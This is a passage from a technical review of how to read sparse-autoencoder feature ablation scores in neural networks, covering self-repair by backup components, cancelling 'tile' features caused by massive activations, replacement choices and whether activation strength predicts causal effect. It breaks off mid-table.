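$\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes under the original prediction, which is twice the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. A dormant backup has a high value because removing it affects the output only once $S$ is gone.

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage. The score was less reliable on other head groups and prompts. It agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

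Researchers disagree about what these responses are. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component disappears. Instead, some later units oppose the component all the time, and removing it leaves them with less to oppose. They tested four models on judging statements true or false, a task for which one or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect. They varied the signal in those neurons step by step and measured each later unit's contribution $E_r$ to the answer. They propose a straight line:

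$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the neurons carry no true-or-false signal, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. A unit that works against the signal, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the units' contributions at intermediate levels fairly well. This suggests that the units respond gradually rather than switching suddenly, although other smooth curves might fit equally well and the evidence comes mostly from one task.

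A model may compensate for an ablation in two ways: dormant backup units become active, and units that normally oppose the ablated one weaken. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one after another, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them. A researcher searching for the compensating unit can ablate candidates in the intact model, where an opposing unit usually has an effect of its own and a dormant backup has none.

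Later layers also cancel writes in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Doubling a layer's write made the next layer oppose it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer roughly cancelled many of the strongest directions in a layer's write and reinforced others.

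If the next layer fully cancels what a feature writes, ablating the feature removes both the write and its cancellation, so the output stays the same. The zero score correctly measures the feature's effect on the output, but the next layer still had to read the write to cancel it.

Because of self-repair, a near-zero score shows only that the model can produce nearly the same output without the feature when later components are free to respond. The feature may still have produced much of the effect in the original run. For example, the three GPT-2 heads help write the name, but 89 percent of the name's lead remains without them.

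These experiments removed or altered heads, neurons or whole layers, which often write much more than a single sparse feature does. If the linear relation found by Ahmad and colleagues also holds for sparse features, the compensating response would shrink in proportion to the write, so it would hide the same share of a small effect as of a large one.

Compensation doesn't always happen, either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for backups after removing a circuit (a set of connected components) that distinguishes living from non-living things. The same search method found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models.

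To test for compensation, a researcher can ablate the feature while holding all later components at their original outputs. If the KL is well above the score from ordinary ablation, changes in those components were masking part of the effect. Freezing one component at a time then shows which of them compensated.

### The wrong inputs or the wrong measure

Some features matter only on prompts the test did not include. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict country names. On prompts about national politics, either component is enough for the prediction, so removing one changes little. On a prompt about rivers, only the geographical component is active, so removing it changes the prediction. A narrow set of prompts can therefore make two components with different roles look redundant.

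The measure can hide an effect even when the prompts are right. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated eight features of an image classifier, using the 50 images that activated each one most. No ablation changed the predicted class of any image, so counting only changed predictions would give all eight features a score of zero. But the classifier's evidence for the predicted class fell slightly, and it fell further when the feature was suppressed across the whole image instead of in one region.

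KL divergence detects shifts in a language model's output probabilities, but it can still miss a feature's effect when the model is nearly certain of its prediction, when the score is averaged over many tokens, or when the effect appears only at a later token. Including prompts with several plausible continuations helps.

### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, since they can make the later ones unnecessary.

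1. Confirm that the feature fires at the positions where the ablation takes place. The evidence for an unread write begins with a clearly non-zero activation and a score no higher than rounding noise. If the feature is silent, the researcher needs different text before going further.

2. Measure the projection. The researcher multiplies the write by the unembedding and by the matrices that later sublayers use to read the residual stream. An unread write changes all logits by nearly the same amount and gets little response from any of those matrices. The logit changes should not be weighted by probability here, because in a confident prediction the weights hide a change as large as the 5 units in the example above.

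3. Ablate the feature jointly with others that promote the same tokens or fire on the same text, and with any likely backup heads. The informative comparison is between removing the whole group and removing the group without this feature. If the write is unread, the two outputs are the same. A joint KL larger than the sum of the single ones is not enough to show redundancy, since small effects in the same direction produce that result too.

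4. Add the feature as well as removing it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why both are necessary. Removal tests can't fully recover a mechanism in which either of two inputs is enough, and tests that restore a component can't fully recover one that needs both inputs. In the two-feature example, restoring one feature after removing both raises the token's probability from 0.333 to 0.987. An unread write changes nothing in such a test, or when added to text on which the feature is normally silent. The added activation should stay within the feature's usual range.

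5. Widen the inputs to include other topics, less certain predictions and later positions. An unread write still scores zero on all of them. This can't rule out an effect on text that nobody has tried, so the finding should name the inputs it covers.

If the next layer cancels what a feature writes, the feature can pass every check except the second. Its score stays at zero when the researcher removes other features, strengthens the write or changes the text, as long as the layer still cancels the whole write. Only the cancelling layer's matrices would show a strong response.

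## What a high score does not establish

A high KL-ablation score means that the model's output changed a lot when a researcher removed the feature's contribution. It does not establish that the model relies on that feature more than on others. The score can be high because of how the autoencoder happened to divide up the model's activity, or because the ablation put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

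### Features that cancel one another

Massive activations, the few coordinates of the residual stream with values far above the rest, can distort a ranking of features by ablation effect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan studied ten models and found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, mainly because of these values. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error has to reproduce this direction, but it can do so with many different sets of features.

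For each model, Delisle and Tan used several random seeds to train TopK autoencoders, which kept the 64 largest activations on each token. They ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the loss, with the autoencoder spliced into the model both with and without the ablation. A feature counted as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in an autoencoder trained from another seed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the five most affected models, the average number without a match was between 43.5 and 48.

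Most of the unmatched features in GPT-2's top 50 had decoder directions partly aligned with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 percent of the features in use, and at most 2.6 percent of the tiles recurred in another run.

A small example shows how tiles get their large effects. Suppose the dominant direction carries 100 units on some token. One feature pointing along it could reproduce this with an activation of 100. Two features could also reproduce it if each had a cosine of 0.2 with the dominant direction and their remaining components pointed in opposite directions. Each would activate at 250 and write 50 units along the dominant direction. Their remaining components, 245 and −245 units along some other direction, would cancel.

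| Features removed | Change along the dominant direction | Change along the other direction | Total length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 50 | 245 | 250 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Because parts of the two features cancel, removing one changes the residual stream more than removing both. Removing one leaves 245 units along a direction where the model had none, and later layers may respond strongly to them. A second training run could use a different direction for the cancelling parts. Its features would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with those from the first run, so none would match, even though both autoencoders reconstruct the signal perfectly.

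To find out which part of a write causes the damage, Delisle and Tan split the write of each top-50 feature into the part along the dominant direction and the rest. Removing only the rest reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the rise in loss in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 78 percent in Pythia-6.9B, and 71 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the damage therefore doesn't come from losing the dominant direction. This test alone doesn't prove cancellation, because an ordinary feature perpendicular to that direction would also score 100 percent. The figure was about 106 percent in the two Gemma 2 models, where most of the top features are ordinary.

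A more direct measurement compares the separate writes with their sum. Delisle and Tan took the features most aligned with the dominant direction and removed the part of each write that lies along it. They then divided the sum of the remaining parts' squared lengths by the squared length of the sum of those parts. Unrelated writes would give a ratio of about 1, and random sets of features gave 0.89 to 0.99. The aligned features gave 1.93 in Gemma 2 9B and 456.6 in Qwen, so in Qwen the remaining parts cancel almost completely.

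The results of ablating Qwen's top 50 features fit this explanation. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats per prediction, from removing each feature separately and from removing all 50 at once.

| Part of each write removed | Sum of 50 separate ablations | All 50 removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole write | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Part outside it | 5.07 | 1.98 |

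Nearly all the damage from ablating the features one at a time comes from the parts that no longer cancel. Those parts do much less damage when the features are ablated together, and most of the damage then comes from losing the dominant direction. This comparison is only rough, because effects on loss don't add up exactly and may level off when the damage is this severe.

As a group, the tiles reproduce a signal that the model uses, but a single tile's score depends heavily on which other features training produced to cancel it.

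### Which models are affected, and how to correct the ranking

Delisle and Tan mainly measured loss, but they also ranked features by KL when they repeated the GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds. Few of the top features matched across runs under either ranking. On average, 5.5 percent of the top 50 features by loss had a match in another run, compared with 4.9 percent of the top 50 by KL.

The two Gemma 2 models largely don't have this problem. Their dominant directions hold only 70 and 78 percent of the variance, and about nine in ten of their top 50 features recur. The layer also matters. In Pythia-1.4B's final layer, the dominant direction holds just 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top 50 features recur.

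Penalising total activation during training, as the $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ term in the basic objective does, can also prevent the problem. In the example above, the two cancelling features have a total activation of 500, compared with 100 for a single aligned feature, so the penalty is smaller for the aligned one. When autoencoders were trained with this penalty, 95 to 100 percent of their top 50 features recurred in every model. TopK and two related methods, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU, limit how many features fire without penalising the size of their activations, and all three produced irreproducible top features in the affected models.

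Adding such a penalty to TopK training in GPT-2 raised the share of top features that recurred across runs from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 percent. However, features partly aligned with the dominant direction still made up 73 percent of the top 50. A feature that recurs in every run could still score high because another feature cancels it in every run.

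Delisle and Tan's main correction, called bypass, removes the dominant direction from the activity before training the autoencoder and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, bypass raised the recurring share of the top-50 features from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. It also improved the reconstruction of everything outside the dominant direction by 33.9 percent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models.

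Researchers with an existing autoencoder can exclude from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the features in use, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recur. In GPT-2, the mean rise in loss from ablating a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so the original ranking had mostly selected features with effects several times larger than those of any ordinary group.

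In GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text, where the massive activations mostly occur, was enough to raise the share of the top 50 that recurred to 70 percent under loss and 80 percent under KL, without any retraining. This shortcut won't work in every model. Excluding the first token lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but leaves it at 99.7 percent in Qwen.

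Correcting the rankings also produced more useful features. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and copied their activations from one sentence to another to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded the aligned features, it worked on 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, which didn't have the problem, the success rate was about 65 percent with either ranking.

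Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that, across several models, layers and kinds of autoencoder, features that recur between seeds carry most of the signal relevant to prediction, and unstable features have weak individual effects. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's result, although the two seem to conflict. Delisle and Tan also found that, over whole dictionaries, features with larger effects recur slightly more often, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. This tendency reverses among roughly the first 150 features in a ranking, which are the ones researchers usually select for study.

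### Zero, average and resampled activations

Setting a sparse feature to zero can produce a combination of activations that never occurs on real text, even though zero is the most common activation of almost any sparse feature. The feature may never be zero while the features that usually accompany it are firing. In the cancellation example, the two features always fire together, so removing one produces such a combination.

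In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in theory and in experiments that common interventions often move a model's internal activity away from its natural distribution. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes their distinction between harmless shifts, which lie in directions that don't affect later computation, and pernicious ones, which activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses naturally.

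A pernicious shift can inflate a KL-ablation score, but a harmless one can't because it doesn't affect the output. In the earlier example, a ReLU neuron receives +5 from the rest of the residual stream and −8 from a feature. If the +5 occurs only when the feature fires, the neuron is inactive on all real text. Ablating the feature activates the neuron, and any resulting change in the prediction counts towards the feature's score. The feature does hold the neuron at zero, but this change comes from a neuron that normally doesn't contribute to the prediction.

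Researchers can't just discard every ablation that moves the activity far, because a long move in a direction the network ignores does no harm, and a short move may be enough to activate a neuron. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

For the features that Delisle and Tan studied, replacing the activation with its average instead of zero did not improve the results. In GPT-2, 4.0 percent of the top 50 recurred with average replacement and 5.5 percent with zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 2.0 and 6.0 percent. The average activation of a rarely firing feature is close to zero. If a feature fires at 250 on 1.4 percent of tokens, its average is 3.5, so replacing 250 with the average still removes 246.5 and breaks the cancellation almost as badly as zero does.

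A replacement drawn from the feature's own positive activations works better. This version of resampling changes the activation only on tokens where the feature fires. Of the top 50 features under this measure, 83 percent recurred in GPT-2 and 96.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 50 percent did in several other models and 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B. When the replacement could also be zero, the figure for GPT-2 fell back to 4 percent.

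Zeroing a feature and resampling its value test different things. Resampling among positive activations tests whether the strength of firing matters, given that the feature fires at all. A feature that always fires at the same strength gets a resampling score of zero, because every replacement equals the original value. Its zero-ablation score may still be high if the model depends on its presence.

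### How far the output moves, and in which direction

A high score does not by itself confirm a feature's label, because features with opposite effects can have the same score. In the earlier "primary" example, ablating a feature lowered the probability of "school" from 0.7 to 0.5, for a KL of 0.085. Suppose ablating another feature raises "school" from 0.7 to 0.86 and shrinks the other two words' probabilities in proportion. The KL is again 0.085, although the first feature was promoting "school" and the second was suppressing it.

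A token's term in the KL sum is positive if ablation makes the token less likely and negative if it makes it more likely. Listing the largest terms of each sign therefore shows which tokens' probabilities changed, without running the model again. But a list from one text may not hold for another.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested how consistent these changes are in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it fired and recorded the change in every logit. Scaling each list of changes to length 1 gives a direction $v_i$ for each context $i$. The average agreement over $n$ contexts is

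$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A value of 1 means that the ablation always changes the logits in the same proportions, and a value near 0 means little overall agreement. The value can be low even when the effects follow a pattern, for example if a feature raises a set of logits in half of the contexts and lowers the same set in the other half. The researchers therefore also tested for opposite effects, several distinct groups of effects, and effects confined to a few dimensions.

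They first examined features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. One might expect removing such a feature to affect similar words each time. Yet a single consistent direction was very rare:

| Autoencoder | Features with enough contexts | One consistent direction | Variation mainly within a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
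| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining features showed no simple pattern. The researchers then examined features that fired consistently while the model copied words, applied rules stated in the prompt, or translated. Of 239 selections, only three had effects in one consistent direction, and three had effects confined to a few dimensions. A feature that helps copy a word must promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects could vary even if its function stayed the same. A label such as "copies an earlier word" might therefore be accurate without naming any particular output words.

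These counts come from a comparison that gives every token's logit the same weight, including tokens with almost no chance of appearing, whereas KL gives most weight to the plausible ones. Two ablations could shift all the plausible tokens in the same way and still appear different because of thousands of improbable ones. The results also come from one layer of one model, and the researchers chose the thresholds for each category. The results are good evidence that one feature can have different effects in different contexts, but the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

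### Other autoencoders and pruned models

Closely matched features from two autoencoders may still have different effects when ablated. Karl Li tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired the features of two autoencoders one to one by the similarity of their decoder directions, then ablated each feature in a pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the change from ablating the first feature.

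The pass rates among 2,560 pairs were 12, 41 and 70 percent in three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance. But a close match didn't guarantee success, since at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder vectors failed.

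The reason is that two features can write in the same direction but fire on different parts of an image. Li measured how far apart their writes were at the layer itself with the error

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' activations across image tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.67, well above the limit of 0.25. Predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Comparing writes at the layer is therefore a way to find likely matches that takes little compute, although a few pairs agreed there and still had different effects on the output.

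Li measured changes in the output of image encoders, not KL in a language model, so the pass rates may differ for language models. The method would transfer easily. If a language-model feature has a high KL score, a researcher can ablate its match in a second autoencoder and check whether the same logits move by similar amounts.

A high KL score also does not establish that a feature will survive when the model is pruned. Borobia and colleagues counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The features that survived best and worst had almost the same mean KL, but reconstruction error may have hidden any difference between them.

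Their results on firing rates make that explanation more likely. When Borobia and colleagues removed the smallest 30 percent of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15 percent of the most frequent fifth did. So the best survivors were probably rare features, which would seldom fire in the ablation test. The two groups' means would be unlikely to agree so closely if the scores had mainly measured the features' own effects.

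A feature's survival after pruning may partly reflect how the autoencoders were trained. Fewer than 4 percent of features matched between two seeds on the same model, while well over half matched between the original and a lightly pruned model. Borobia and colleagues used one seed as the reference for these comparisons. If the two autoencoders also started from the same random weights, some features may have matched because training had barely moved them. This would be most likely for rare features, which training updates least often. Testing whether surviving features matter more would require training the two autoencoders from different seeds, restoring the reconstruction error, and comparing features that fire equally often.

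## How well activation strength tracks causal effect

In Picozzi's test on Pythia-410M, ranking 303 ablations by activation alone matched their ranking by effect with a correlation of 0.896. That correlation doesn't show whether two features that fire equally strongly have similar effects. Two studies from 2026 tested this by ablating a feature and a control of similar size and comparing the results, but they defined size differently.

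### Controls with equally long decoder directions

Liu and Deng tested whether features that favour a coherent set of words affect the output more than other features do. They projected each decoder direction onto the unembedding and selected features whose ten most favoured tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, with a few tokens scoring clearly higher than the rest. They took the features from two public collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B (16,384 features per layer) and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B (32,768 per layer).

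They drew 100 of these token-aligned features from each of eight layers per model. For each feature, they took the passage that activated it most on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features. They cut the passage off at the token where the activation peaked and set the feature to zero. The control was a feature from the same layer that failed all three selection tests, fired at the same position, and had a decoder direction whose length was within 5 percent of the original feature's. They found suitable controls for 1,289 of the 1,600 features.

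The median KL was between 0.016 and 0.378 for the token-aligned features, depending on the layer, and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for the controls. The table shows three layers from each model.

| Model and layer | Pairs | Median KL, token-aligned | Median KL, control | Ratio | Activation gap that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 99 | 0.0156 | 0.0001 | about 160 | about 12 times |
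| Gemma 2 9B, layer 25 | 97 | 0.0518 | 0.0003 | about 170 | about 13 times |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 83 | 0.3782 | 0.0005 | about 760 | about 28 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 92 | 0.0677 | 0.0035 | 19 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 62 | 0.1918 | 0.0048 | 40 | 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 51 | 0.1227 | 0.0017 | 72 | 8 times |

As in their attention experiment, Liu and Deng did not match activations. Each token-aligned feature was at its own peak, while its control only had to fire on the same token. KL grows with the square of the activation for small writes, so the last column takes the square root of the ratio to show how much more strongly the token-aligned features would have to fire to explain the whole gap. In layer 16 of Llama, they would have to fire about four times as strongly as their controls, which is quite plausible for features at their peak. The 28-fold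 difference needed in layer 40 of Gemma seems less likely, so direction probably accounts for some of the gap there.

Liu and Deng also measured the logit of the token that each token-aligned feature favoured most. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for those features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls, and the token-aligned feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. This comparison gives the token-aligned feature an advantage, because there is no particular reason to expect the control to affect that token. Across the 16 layers, the typical ratio of the token-aligned median to the control median was about 35 for the logit and about 115 for KL. Since KL grows with the square of the logit changes, a KL ratio of 115 corresponds to logit changes only about 11 times as large. The ratio for the chosen token was therefore about three times the equivalent ratio over the whole vocabulary.

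Even without the controls, these results show that a feature can fire at its peak and have a modest effect. Half of the token-aligned features in layer 10 of Gemma changed the next-token distribution by less than 0.016 nats at their highest recorded activation. If the model were choosing evenly between two tokens, a change of 0.016 nats would shift the odds to about 59–41, and the median change in layer 40 would shift them to about 86–14. Each passage ended at the peak, so the experiment didn't measure effects on later tokens, and features in earlier layers may have larger effects than these figures show.

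### Controls with similar activations

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched controls by activation instead. They also say that Gemma Scope's decoder directions all have length 1. If so, Liu and Deng's matching by length excluded no Gemma features.

Cho and colleagues studied features that fire on a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". For the ablations, they identified these features by how closely each feature's decoder direction matched one token's embedding. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary, covering three Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model, ablated each feature wherever it fired, and averaged the change in the logit of its own word. As controls, they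 used random features from the same dictionary whose average activation, when they fired, was between half and twice that of the single-token feature.

In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating controls did. Across the seven combinations, the median change ranged from −0.0024 to −0.374 for single-token features and from 0 to −0.0012 for controls.

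Cho and colleagues tested whether strong firing explained why single-token features had larger effects than their controls. They divided the Gemma 2 2B features, 2,626 from Gemma Scope and 4,574 from a set of BatchTopK autoencoders, into quarters by activation. They then compared each feature with its controls using a rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 if the single-token feature always has the larger effect and 0 if neither tends to. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest. The kind of feature therefore mattered even among weakly firing features, but the difference became more consistent as activation increased.

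The controls may have had almost no effect simply because most of them were inactive. Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token feature fired, and they don't describe checking that the controls fired there too. Only a small fraction of features fire on any token, so a random control would usually be inactive at a given position, and ablating it would remove nothing. The median change among controls was zero to five decimal places in two of the seven combinations, as one would expect if most of them were inactive.

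A second comparison makes this more plausible. To check whether ablating any feature that points towards a word's embedding would lower that word's logit, Cho and colleagues chose new controls with decoder directions as close as possible to the embedding. These controls are more likely to fire on the word, and some had large effects. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating them lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested. However, the new controls differed from the random ones in direction and probably also in how often they fired at the tested positions, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

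The choice of logit also limits what the experiment shows. When a feature fires on "triangle", the experiment measures the logit of "triangle" as the next word, which is usually an unlikely continuation. If its probability is 0.0001 and ablation lowers its logit by 0.37, about the median for Llama, without changing any other logits, the KL would be only about 0.000007 nats. Conversely, a control could change the logits of every plausible next word and still score zero if the logit of "triangle" stayed the same.

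Many of the single-token features had little effect even on their own word. Only 13 percent of the features for content nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1 on average when ablated, compared with 58 percent of those for numbers and digits. Single-token features have some of the clearest activation patterns in any dictionary, so a clear label is weak evidence of a large effect.

The effect of ablating a feature for the same word also depends on the dictionary. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the word's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK autoencoder. In layer 1, Cho and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders that kept different numbers of features per token. Ablation lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100. They attribute this to features competing for a fixed number of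 places, since the effect hardly changed with the number of active features in JumpReLU autoencoders, which have no such limit. The trend is clear in the averages, but the rank correlation among individual TopK features was only 0.077.

### How often a feature fires

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared how often features fire with their estimated causal effect in 20 autoencoders of four types: standard ReLU, gated, TopK and p-anneal, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. They measured frequency as the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and counted a feature as causal if its attribution score exceeded a threshold. The attribution score was the average size of the feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the output measure.

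The overall rank correlation was 0.24, well below the 0.70 that Sarkar and Deka set in advance as their criterion. The correlation was 0.74 for TopK autoencoders but between −0.70 and −0.10 for the standard, gated and p-anneal autoencoders, so rare features were more likely to count as causal in those three.

Sarkar and Deka explain the exception by how TopK selects features. TopK keeps only the strongest activations on each token, so a feature with generally high activations is kept more often. Frequency and strength therefore rise together, and the attribution score includes activation as a factor. In the other types, a rare feature can still fire strongly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by separating strength from frequency.

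The negative correlations are surprising because the attribution score is an average over inputs. If two features had the same effect each time they fired, the more frequent one would score higher. Rare features can score higher only if they have much larger effects when they fire.

It is less clear that KL ablation would give the same result. Sarkar and Deka's scores had a rank correlation of 0.838 with the effects of activation patching, which replaces activations with values from another run, but only 0.36 with the effects of setting activations to zero. The correlation with the effects of replacing activations with their average was 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. Sarkar and Deka also describe the frequency comparison inconsistently, as between features and as across the 20 autoencoders. If each data point is an autoencoder, there are only about five points for each type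 of autoencoder, too few to establish even the sign of a correlation.

Sarkar and Deka also compared autoencoders with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From the smallest to the largest, the number of features that fired on more than one token in 10,000 rose by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number above a fixed causal threshold rose by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427.

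Part of this gap may come from larger dictionaries splitting a feature into several weaker ones, each below the threshold. The result also depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold one tenth as high, the causal count rose 21-fold, faster than the number of firing features. At three tenths, it rose 12-fold. The paper's appendix reports rises of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds between a quarter of the original and four times as high, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold rise.

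In another experiment, Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained encoder of the smallest dictionary with a random one, which changed when features fired but not their decoder directions. Nearly all the features then fired, and the number above the threshold rose from 328 to 3,040. When they kept the trained encoder and used random decoder directions, the number fell to 225. Assigning the trained directions to the wrong features reduced it to 170.

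More firing was likely to raise the count, because activation is a factor in the score. More than half of the original count remained even with the wrong directions, which is more informative. Most random directions have some effect on the output, so a feature with a large activation can pass a low threshold even if it hasn't learned a useful direction. It is unclear from these counts whether the same features passed each time, and a damaged reconstruction could also have changed the gradients.

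### Image classifiers and robot policies

Researchers have found similar gaps between activity and effect outside language models. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose layers consist of channels that each respond to a visual pattern. They estimated how much each channel contributed to the classifier's top answer on 50,000 images. The simplest such estimate multiplies a channel's activation by the gradient of the output:

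$$c_j = h_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

Their main method, integrated gradients, computes the gradient at several steps instead of once, so that the contributions add up to the output score. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. A channel could therefore be active on an image without contributing much to the score.

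Activation also can't show whether a channel raises or lowers the top score. Activations in ResNet-50 are never negative, even when a channel's contribution is. A channel might add 3 to the top score because of one part of an image and subtract 3 because of another, for a net contribution of zero. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but the two were less closely related in later layers.

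Melander and colleagues used ablation to test whether contributions identified the channels that mattered for recognizing a class of image. They trained one autoencoder on contributions and another on activations, found the component of each that best tracked the class, and removed the channels with the largest weights in that component. When they selected channels by contribution, they had to remove fewer to eliminate recognition of the class. Removing about 2 percent of channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and hardly affected other classes. The activation-based method was a stronger baseline than choosing the most active channels, because it also selected channels by how well their joint activity tracked the class.

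In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared ways of selecting sparse features in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They studied two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on simulated tasks and used three scores to rank features:

- average activation over the whole task
- average activation around key moments, which they identified from the path of the robot's arm
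- how closely the activation followed a sudden pulse or step at those moments, after subtracting its average

They also picked a random set of the remaining features that fired. To test a feature, they scaled its activation up or down and added only the resulting change to the model's internal activity, which left the reconstruction error unchanged.

In OpenVLA, the features that changed at key moments most affected the robot's success, so average activation was not the best guide to causal effect. In π0.5, interventions chosen by almost any of the scores made the part that generates movements fail, but changing single features hardly affected the model's vision-language part. The same ranking method can therefore work well in one part of a model and poorly in another.

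Success rates also miss some effects. Jin and colleagues found that changing one feature could alter the robot's movements without changing whether it completed the task.

Jin and colleagues found an even clearer case of size failing to predict effect when they checked the autoencoders. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variance, yet using it in place of the original activity cut the success rate from 68 percent to zero. At layer 11 of π0.5's vision-language part, a reconstruction that captured 96.3 percent gave a success rate of 97.8 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for the unaltered model. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce actions. OpenVLA chooses seven tokens per action, each from 256 possible values, so a small error can change a choice and affect every later step. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which tolerate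 small errors better.

### Within one feature and across features

The quadratic formula helps explain why activation can be a good guide in one comparison and a poor one in another. Writing $g$ for a feature's sensitivity, $d^\top G\,d$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx 2\ln z + \ln g - \ln 2$$

The sensitivity $g$ stays nearly constant for one feature in similar contexts, but it can differ so much between features that the more active one has the smaller effect:

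| | Sensitivity | Activation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
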